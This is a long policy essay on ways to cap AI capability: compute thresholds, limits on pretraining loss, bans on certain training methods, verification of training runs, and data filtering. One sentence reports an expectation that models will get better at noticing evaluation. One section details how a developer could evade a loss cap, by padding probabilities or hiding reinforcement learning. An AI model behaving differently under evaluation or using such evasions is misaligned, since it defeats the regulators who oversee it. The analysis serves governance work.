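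The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. As with Miotti's definition, nobody could safely test for that in full. The treaty therefore uses training compute as a practical substitute. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the parties will legally presume that it is trying to build superintelligence.

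A numerical limit also suits governments that do not trust each other. American and Chinese officials would find it harder to dispute a total in FLOP than a judgment about whether a model was close to superintelligence. As a precedent for agreeing on a figure in advance, Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

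Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, so the ceiling would forbid many models that its supporters do not fear. They defend it as a safety margin, partly because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. This defence is persuasive only if the danger is extreme. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, but someone who thinks the chance is negligible has little reason to accept such a wide margin.

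Both proposals still depend on capability tests to keep the limit up to date. Al Ramiah and colleagues would revise it when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, and the treaty's technical body would test new models for a similar purpose. If those tests missed an ability, the limit could be too high for every developer at once. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore add a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

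## The case for limiting pretraining loss

Both compute proposals would need regular revision as training methods improve, and much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on prediction error would need less revision, because it treats two base models the same if they predict equally well, however much compute each took. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

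Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit on pretraining loss on 22 November 2026. In his essay for OpenAI, he argues that surprising new abilities arise during pretraining, so anyone who wants warning of them should monitor it. He also expects prediction error to stay informative for longer than benchmarks. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity, a measure of prediction error, throughout.

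Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent because AI may soon take over much of the research on pretraining. OpenAI's models recently began solving open problems in mathematics, one after another, and he can imagine a similar run of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

He wants common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. The monitoring milestone for passing the first limit might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. As PYMNTS points out, he proposed no figure for the first limit and no date.

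### How the measure works

A base model reads a test text and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. The measurement uses only the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. If the text has N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and the perplexity is exp(L). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the same steps in words: take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, then average.

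Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 0.83. The perplexity is exp(0.83), or about 2.3, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. The fourth token accounts for more than two-thirds of the sum of the negative logarithms.

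Lower scores on this measure are better, so a cap on capability sets a minimum score. A limit of 0.80 would forbid base models that score below 0.80.

Pretraining loss is attractive to inspectors because a given base model has only one score on a given text, with no prompts or harness to vary. If the developer has handed over the real model, an inspector can show compliance as conclusively as a violation. Inspectors can also repeat the measurement during pretraining and stop the run as it approaches the limit, before anyone has turned the model into something useful.

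According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't measure whether a model's statements are true. A model can be very good at predicting text that is full of mistakes.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki's essay links several levels of log-perplexity to the abilities OpenAI saw in its models. The two middle columns below follow from the formulas above. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

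| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation; basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached when he wrote | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further "transformative" abilities, which he cannot name |

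He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well between 0.68 and 0.70, and models to get better at noticing when they are being evaluated. He wants developers to agree on how to test such models by the time anyone first uses them.

All the measured figures come from one test set, and a different one might have produced a different curve. The Hindustan Times describes the set as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge pretraining progress. Outsiders cannot check the numbers because the test set and the base models are private. Pachocki concedes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

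### Comparing one developer with another

One other company, Microsoft, has published a figure on the same test. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set, and the model scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, reported the score in a reply to Pachocki, which Mowshowitz reproduces, and said it was roughly comparable to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

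In October, Suleyman told Microsoft staff that the company's new base model took a quarter of the compute that OpenAI used for the GPT-5.6 Sol model. The claim appears in 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Business Insider. Suleyman relied on private information about OpenAI's model, so this ratio is also hard to check. If the ratio is right, a compute cap set at half of OpenAI's total would permit Microsoft's model and forbid OpenAI's, whereas a cap on log-perplexity would treat them alike because they predict text about equally well.

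The two scores are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Most developers use different ones. A longer token contains more text and is harder to guess, so a model with long tokens gets a worse score per token even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well. Suleyman suggests that developers may need to report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = L ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

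Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats (natural-logarithm units) into bits, so a log-perplexity of 0.80 nats per token is 1.15 bits per token. That is 0.29 bits per byte if the average token is 4 bytes long, but 0.38 if it is 3 bytes long. A limit of 0.80 nats per token would therefore stop a developer using 3-byte tokens at a much weaker model than a rival using 4-byte tokens. To predict text as well as the rival's model, the developer's model would need a log-perplexity of 0.60 nats per token, which is below the limit.

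Bits per byte also measures how well a model can compress data, which explains why Pachocki calls these models compressors. A program that uses a model's predictions to compress a file can store each byte in about that many bits. At 0.29 bits per byte, the file shrinks to less than 4% of its original size, not counting the size of the model.

Changing the unit does not make up for differences in training data. A company that trained mainly on code would reach a limit measured on code sooner than one that trained mainly on biology papers, even if the second company's model was more dangerous. Inspectors would need to measure loss on several kinds of text, and somebody would have to decide how to weight each one.

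Comparison also requires other developers to take part. The Hindustan Times doubts that Anthropic and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, will accept a shared limit. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests. He wants the company to publish its figures, but thinks securities law may prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its IPO ends. He would at first accept a separate series of scores from each company, since each series would show how fast that company is moving even if the scores could not be compared across companies.

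### A test set that is both secret and shared

Microsoft could use OpenAI's test set because of the two companies' unusual relationship, and Suleyman calls this access a special case. A common limit would need a shared test set that developers could not see in advance.

Test text is usually kept secret because a model scores too well on text it has trained on. Under a cap, that would make a model look more advanced than it is, and a harmless model might fail. A developer trying to evade the cap would want its model to look less advanced. If it knew the text, it could leave similar material out of pretraining, or make the model recognise the test and predict it badly.

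But every developer's model has to be run on the same text, so either the models must be sent to inspectors or the text must be sent to developers. Developers will not want to send out their most valuable models, and the text may not stay secret for long once developers have it. An embedded evaluator could bring the text into the developer's building and supervise the test there.

Inspectors could also use fresh text each time. Ivanov's study of open-weight models, described below, used only text newer than anything the models had trained on. But one month's text may be easier to predict than another's, so a score of 0.80 on a new set may not be equivalent to 0.80 on an old one. Inspectors could correct for this by running a few old base models on every new set and stating the limit relative to those models' scores.

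### Progress after pretraining

Pachocki concedes the most damaging objection, which is that reasoning raises capability without changing log-perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had a similar log-perplexity to GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

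Research on capability supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of general capability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time developers were scaling up reinforcement learning and inference compute. The exception was a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such work. A limit just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have done little to prevent any of these gains.

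Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tried to measure this gap. He used the open-weight reasoning models that had both a score on Epoch's index and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. The resulting 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's log-perplexity on nine datasets of web text, code and miscellaneous material, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers.

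He then fitted a simple equation:

index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The term c is the yearly rise in score among models whose base models predict equally well. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores. Over the same period, the scores of the best open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year. The estimate of c is 52% of that rate, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

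If the same proportion held under a cap, freezing log-perplexity would roughly halve the pace of progress. Two years under the cap would add about 13.8 points, slightly more than open-weight developers normally gain in one year. At the ends of the interval, the cap would slow progress by almost two-thirds or by only a quarter. Ivanov thinks a cap could at most halve the pace, but says that this might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount.

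He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially once a cap has made post-training and inference compute the only ways to improve. Developers would then move money and researchers into those areas, which could make progress faster than 52%. Progress could also be slower, because some of the yearly gain may come from developers of open-weight models training on the answers of stronger closed models. A cap that held back every base model would eventually reduce that part of the gain too.

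A fixed limit on log-perplexity would not keep capability fixed. It automatically accounts for better pretraining methods, but not for better post-training. As post-training improved, a regulator would have to periodically raise the minimum permitted log-perplexity and forbid base models that had been legal the year before. Compute limits need the same kind of revision.

### Choosing the number

A regulator would also have to decide where to set the first limit, with little evidence to go on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of log-perplexity. Pachocki agrees that they were not clear in advance, and sees this as a reason to have a limit, since no test can look for abilities that nobody has thought of. This is a fair argument for caution, but it gives no reason to choose a limit of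 0.72 over one of 0.70.

An earlier paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), notes that smaller models can do well at tasks once thought to require large ones, and studies how such abilities relate to prediction error, or loss. OpenAI's evidence is weaker because its models improved in many ways at once. Mowshowitz accepts that the company's mathematical results began with the model at 0.76, but asks how much of the association merely reflects general improvement over time. Better post-training of the same model may also have contributed.

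Equal steps in log-perplexity may not be equal steps in ability either. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares log-perplexity to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. Pachocki gives a more specific reason, which is that text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some error. Nobody knows how much. If that minimum were 0.60 on OpenAI's test set, a model that improved from 0.80 to 0.70 would have removed half of its avoidable error. If the minimum were 0.30, the same improvement would have removed only a fifth. Pachocki expects ever smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. A limit set near the minimum would therefore need very precise measurement.

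Developers may not have long to settle these questions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. It would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

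The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. According to Ivanov, one of Ord's criticisms is that OpenAI tested its models on code, which recent models have been trained on more heavily. They could have become much better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. If so, a limit based on this test set would partly be a limit on specialisation in code. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but cannot rule it out, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small. He adds that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

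Ivanov's data provide a partial answer to Ord. His result barely changed when he used web text or miscellaneous material instead of code, and models that predicted one kind of text well generally predicted the others well too. Code therefore seems a reasonable stand-in for text in general, at least among open-weight models. The data do not show that OpenAI's particular code is a reasonable stand-in, or that the company's 2026 models improved equally on every kind of text. OpenAI could largely resolve the question by running the same 13 models on several other kinds of text and publishing the results.

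### Raising the measured loss on purpose

A developer near the limit would want its model to look like a worse predictor than it is. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. If the test contains a Z, the model assigns zero probability to the correct token, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. He suspects that less contrived tricks of the same kind exist.

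A developer can easily evade a limit on pretraining loss at almost no cost. Suppose a base model's log-perplexity must be at least 0.80, and a model scores 0.76. Its developer adds a meaningless token to the vocabulary and makes the model give it 5% of the probability at every position. Every real token now gets 95% of its former probability, so the log-perplexity rises by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and the model passes at 0.81. The developer then removes the extra token for the commercial product, which restores the original model.

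An inspector with full access to the model could find this trick by looking for tokens that never occur in real text. Other methods would be harder to spot. A developer could leave most code out of pretraining, pass a test based on code, and then teach the model to program in a later stage it called post-training. Pachocki accepts that new methods can blur the line between pretraining and post-training. Inspectors could test on many kinds of text and repeat the measurement after any later stage that used large amounts of new data.

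Inspectors could also train the submitted model briefly on ordinary text. If its log-perplexity fell sharply after a few hours, they would have good reason to think that the developer had suppressed its ability to predict text. But this check shares some of the difficulty of capability tests, since inspectors would have to show that no change requiring little compute would make the model predict much better. That search is narrower than a search for every dangerous use of a model, because inspectors are looking for improvement in a single number.

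Developers also need accurate pretraining loss figures for their own work. OpenAI uses its log-perplexity figures to judge whether its pretraining research is working, and a company that gave inspectors false figures would still have to keep the true ones for its researchers. An embedded evaluator with access to those records could compare them with the reported figures.

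## The case for restricting how a model is trained

A cap on pretraining loss does not restrict post-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter ones despite the cap. Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's proposal for such a cap, but expect that a lasting slowdown would need other limits too.

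A regulator could limit a model's capability by restricting how developers train it. If a model learns only by imitating human work, its ability should stay near that of the people it copies. Training that rewards results does not have this limit. Programs that learned Go by playing to win found their own strategies and overtook the best human players. If imitation does keep a model near the human level, a regulator could check how developers train their models instead of measuring what the models can do.

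*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed an early version of this idea. Conjecture wanted to build systems whose abilities people could predict and bound, such as a program "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Developers would reproduce the steps of human thought, but not the neurons, using parts they understood wherever possible. Conjecture's test of success was whether an organisation would work much as before if these systems replaced people in it. Existing laws could govern such systems too, because they assume that whoever they govern has roughly human abilities.

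Commenters on the post objected that people do not know how to build safe institutions even out of humans, and cited the race to develop AI as evidence. They also argued that nobody can copy the traits that make humans safe without knowing what those traits are. Conjecture said its approach would not prevent deliberate misuse, and it kept most of the technical details private.

Conjecture would not have accepted an ordinary language model as a bounded system, even one trained only on human text. It objected to models that nobody understands and pointed out that people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. A rule that restricts only the training method does not require anyone to understand the model, so it relies entirely on imitation to limit the model's abilities.

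### Three possible rules

A regulator could turn the idea into law in several ways. These versions are illustrations and do not come from any draft law:

- Developers may not use outcome-based reinforcement learning at all.
- Developers may spend no more than 5% of a model's training compute on outcome-based reinforcement learning.
- Developers may not train on certain named data, such as research on making viruses more transmissible.

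An outright ban on reinforcement learning needs a careful definition, because a developer could get some of the same effect and call it imitation. The developer could have its model attempt every problem 1,000 times, discard the failures, and train the model to imitate its own successes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning of this kind as making correct answers more probable and incorrect ones less probable. Imitating successes also makes correct answers more probable. The ban would therefore have to cover any training on a model's own work that somebody has selected by result. It could hardly cover human work selected by result, because that would include textbooks, whose proofs were chosen for being correct.

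A limit set as a share of training compute favours the largest developers. A 5% limit allows 5 × 10²³ FLOP for a developer that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten times as much for one that trains with 10²⁶. A fixed limit in FLOP would avoid this. Either way, the regulator would have to decide whether to count only the operations that adjust the model, or also those that generate its attempts.

Excluding data is a narrower measure that aims to keep one kind of knowledge out of a model, not to limit its general ability. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is broader than all three rules, since it would permit only methods on an approved list.

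### Whether imitation keeps a model near the human level

A mathematical result supports training by imitation. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) considers an ideal model that copies a group of experts perfectly, giving each answer exactly as often as the group does. Its average score equals the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them.

The result no longer holds if the user lowers the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. Suppose that 40% of weak chess players would find the best move in a position, while the other 60% would make a dozen different mistakes. A model that copies the group perfectly finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, the same model chooses the most common move, as if the players had voted. It then finds the best move every time, because no single mistake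 is as common.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on real games. They started with about a billion games from the chess website Lichess and kept only those by players rated below a certain limit. They then trained small models to predict the written record of each game one character at a time, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

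| Highest player rating in the training data | Model's rating at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its training data |

Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should take about 95% of the points. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where a weak player is liable to blunder.

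Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed to improve because better players' mistakes are less varied. Their data fit this explanation, since players chose from a narrower range of moves in the sets with higher rating limits. Voting also cannot remove a mistake that most people share. If 60% of players made the same wrong move, the model would make it every time. Zhang and colleagues say their experiment gives no evidence that a model could find solutions that human experts could not.

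A rule on training methods could still work despite this result if its purpose is to keep AI near the level of the best human experts. The chess models outperformed weak players by making fewer of the blunders those players make, and the gain had disappeared by a rating of 1500, far below master level. But three small models of one game are weak evidence that models trained by imitation would stop improving at the top of the human range in other fields.

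Combining specialists creates a different problem. Suppose ten experts each know one of ten fields perfectly and guess among ten possible answers to each question in the other nine. Each expert gets 19% of all questions right. If all ten answer every question, the right answer makes up 19% of the responses and each wrong answer 9%. A model that imitates them and always picks the most common response gets every question right. No human can match it across all ten fields, even though it only equals the relevant expert in each one. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

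In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with imitation, arguing that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product. Similarly, scientists can copy a measurement from an instrument into a paper, while a model has to work it out from the description of the experiment. Predicting human text perfectly would therefore require abilities that no human has.

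That argument concerns the direction in which training pushes a model, and is little evidence of how far the model gets. Passages like these are rare, so a model can fail on almost all of them and still reach a low average error. Pachocki credits the mathematical results to better prediction, but they presumably came from a system that had also been through post-training, so they don't show how far imitation can go by itself either.

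A model that reasoned only as well as a person could still do more than one person can. If it solves a difficult problem in one attempt out of a hundred, and a program can check the answers, 500 attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one success. A thousand copies running around the clock at ten times human speed could do as much work in a day as 30,000 people on eight-hour shifts. None of the three rules restricts repeated attempts or the number and speed of copies.

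### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The value of a ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning depends on whether that training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They wanted to know what a model could solve at all, so they gave it many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

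pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

The models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models overtook the trained ones when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the success rate within 256 attempts.

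Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since the answer to a mathematics problem is often a short number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them it had reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models more efficient at finding solutions that were already within their range, and often narrows that range.

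Later research supports parts of this conclusion. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the narrowing to problems the base model rarely solves, where the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it finds a right one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed what models wrote but did not reshape how they internally represented arithmetic errors.

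Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a model can learn new things even while its score over many attempts is falling. Training usually gives the model about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model could almost certainly already solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more training on that problem cannot raise its score over 256 attempts and mostly makes its answers more alike. In their experiment, between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, a model's success rate on the first attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its success rate within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

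Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. But the base model may already have been able to solve some of them, since a model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. They trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and the model's score within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

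*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that this disagreement is partly about wording. A long solution works only if every step is right. A model that gets each of 30 steps right 80% of the time completes the solution in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model succeeds in 21% of attempts. It has learned no new step, but it can now solve problems it almost never solved before. A regulator who worries about what people can do with a model has good reason to count this as added ability.

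The answer also depends on the base model, according to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026). The paper distinguishes models that sometimes produce a whole solution, models that can do each step but cannot combine them, and models that lack some of the steps. In tests of three small models on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning could fail even when a model could do every step, because the model never produced a complete solution to reward. With a modest number of worked examples to start from, reinforcement learning produced large gains. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models needed only minimal exposure to an unfamiliar context in pretraining before reinforcement learning could reliably carry their skills over to it.

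*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate fundamental and unresolved. The experiments by Yue, Chen and Qu all used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Yue and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning on a larger scale would eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

### What a ban would achieve

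If Yue and colleagues are right, a ban would make models less reliable without removing much of their ability. The formal definition of capability given earlier counts fine-tuning as part of elicitation. A base model that could reach a dangerous level after a short course of reinforcement learning is therefore already over the cap, if the elicitation budget covers that training. Users of a legal model could also offset some of its unreliability by running it many times.

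A ban would protect best against dangers where the model's output is hardest to test, because repeated attempts with an unreliable model help only if somebody can pick out the successes. An attacker can easily tell whether a program has broken into a computer, so a ban would give little protection against cyberattacks. Checking whether a new toxin works takes a laboratory and time, so an unreliable model would be much less useful for making one.

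If Chen and colleagues are right, a ban would also block some abilities that repeated attempts could not easily recover, so it would sacrifice more benefits. A ban would presumably have prevented much of the progress that Mowshowitz credits to post-training, including improvements in ordinary programming and mathematics that few people object to.

Whichever side is right, a ban on reinforcement learning would still let developers build better base models. This would make violations more tempting over time, because reinforcement learning produces more capable models when it starts from stronger base models. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a cap on perplexity, unused improvements would similarly pile up, and anyone who broke the rule or stole the improvements could catch up very quickly. Under a ban on reinforcement learning, a violator with a good base model would need only the last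 stage of training. A limit of 5% would have the same weakness, since a strong base model might need less than 5% to reach a dangerous level. A rule on training method would therefore need to be combined with a limit on pretraining.

### Learning from another model

A developer can also get the benefits of reinforcement learning without using it, through *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate the output of another. Yue and colleagues studied a small model that had been trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model that owes its skill largely to reinforcement learning. The small model solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to help when the number of attempts was large. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation had given the small model new ways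 of reasoning.

The small model acquired these through imitation alone. If a ban applied to each model separately, the small model's developer would have complied, even though another developer had done the forbidden training. A regulator could close this loophole by allowing models to imitate only human work. Rules that exclude certain data from training would need the same restriction, because a model that had never seen a paper on dangerous viruses could still learn the paper's contents from the answers of a model that had.

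A restriction on training a model on another model's output is difficult to apply to text from the internet. People publish AI-written text without labelling it, and often edit it first. A developer could honestly fail to notice that its data included thousands of another model's solutions, and a dishonest developer could claim the same. Inspectors could reasonably require developers to record where they got their data, and could prohibit them from collecting another model's answers directly, but could not expect a large collection of recent web pages to contain no AI-written text.

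### Checking how a developer trained a model

Restricting how a model is trained, rather than what it can do, gives inspectors an important advantage because a training run is a limited series of steps that the developer can record in full. This record, called a *training transcript*, consists of the code, the data in the order it was used, the random numbers, and regular *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the model's parameters.

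*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) describes a way to test such a record. An inspector chooses two consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks whether the result matches the later one. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would have to rely on samples. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and inspectors repeat 20. If the developer secretly used reinforcement learning in 100 segments, the inspectors have an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer slipped forbidden data into a single segment, the chance of picking it is only 2%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting violations that span many segments than those confined to a few.

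Repeated training never gives exactly the same result, because chips differ slightly in how they round numbers. Inspectors therefore have to allow some margin, and other researchers found ways to exploit that margin to forge transcripts. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) with further checks, which caught all the forgeries known at the time. In their scheme, the developer commits to its random numbers in advance, so it cannot choose convenient ones later. Inspectors also test the model on the data the developer declared for each segment, because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the model does not improve on that data, the declaration is probably false.

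A genuine transcript does not prove that the developer did no other training. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) addresses this by proposing that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters in their memory. The developer would have to account for each snapshot with a transcript, and governments would track the supply of chips. Inspectors enforcing a ban on reinforcement learning would also need to compare the last checkpoint with the model that customers use. If the two differ, the transcript leaves out a later stage of training.

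Without a transcript, reinforcement learning is hard to tell apart from ordinary use of a model. Many of the chips generate attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers, and they do not have to exchange data constantly as chips do in pretraining. Erben and colleagues observe that self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, also relies heavily on this kind of computation.

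Much of a training run can look like ordinary use. Learning from a generated token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, but a model has to generate text one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently. If utilisation is 5% during generation and 40% during learning, generation takes up roughly 73% of the chips' time. A developer could do the generating and the learning in separate data centres, and the one generating text would look much like one that serves customers.

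An inspector with access to the network could still find signs of training. The chips that generate attempts would keep receiving new versions of the model, and their output would go to a program that scores it. The inspector could also compare the amount of text the chips produced with the amount that customers received. An inspector with only satellite images and electricity bills could not make any of these checks.

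Inspectors inside the company could read the code. The Scher treaty would have them do so before every monitored run, and Larsen and colleagues would have auditors of a perplexity cap read the training algorithms and datasets. But Larsen and colleagues also expect cases where it is unclear whether a developer is evading the rule. A developer might train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and both are probably still imitation. A ban on reinforcement learning would be harder to apply to examples that a model wrote and a person corrected, or to human examples that a program selected because they led to good results.

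### Leaving out dangerous data

Researchers have tested data exclusion more directly than the other two rules. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. These models knew little about the subject and did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood over ten times more of this fine-tuning than models given safeguards after pretraining.

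Processing 300 million tokens with a model of this size takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual formula, or roughly nine hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. Computing power would therefore not stop somebody who wanted to restore the knowledge. They would still need to find enough of the right text, which is easier for some subjects than for others.

Results from filtering vary between experiments. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering had reduced a model's advantage over random guessing by about a third on questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is useful but leaves most of the advantage in place. Rathi and Radford found a much larger effect in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training text and kept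 the rest of each document. Their largest filtered model was only about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, although even the largest was small by commercial standards.

Filtering does not prevent a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find, or when a user would not know what to look for.

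Filtering training data also works only if developers can separate the dangerous material from everything else. They can do this for parts of virology, which are covered in a limited number of specialised papers. Breaking into computers requires much the same knowledge as writing and repairing software, so a developer would have to remove so much code that the model would no longer be useful to programmers. Skill at AI research draws on mathematics, programming and general reasoning, and a developer could not remove all of that and still have a capable model.

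## The case for laws that combine compute and capability

None of the limits described so far is both well aimed and easy to check. A law can achieve some of each by defining the models it covers by their capability and having the regulator use compute to presume which models those are. A developer can try to show that the presumption is wrong about its model, and the regulator can add models that the presumption missed.

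Lawyers call this kind of assumption a *rebuttable presumption*, and courts use such presumptions when a fact is hard to prove. Many legal systems, for example, presume that a person missing for seven years is dead unless evidence shows otherwise. A presumption based on compute lets a regulator act before training starts. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the model and the test results.

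The European Union's AI Act is the fullest example. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls the compute figure an "initial threshold" and says that capability benchmarks should supplement it. The Act uses the combination as a trigger, and turning it into a cap would take several changes.

### How the AI Act finds its target

The Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk that comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

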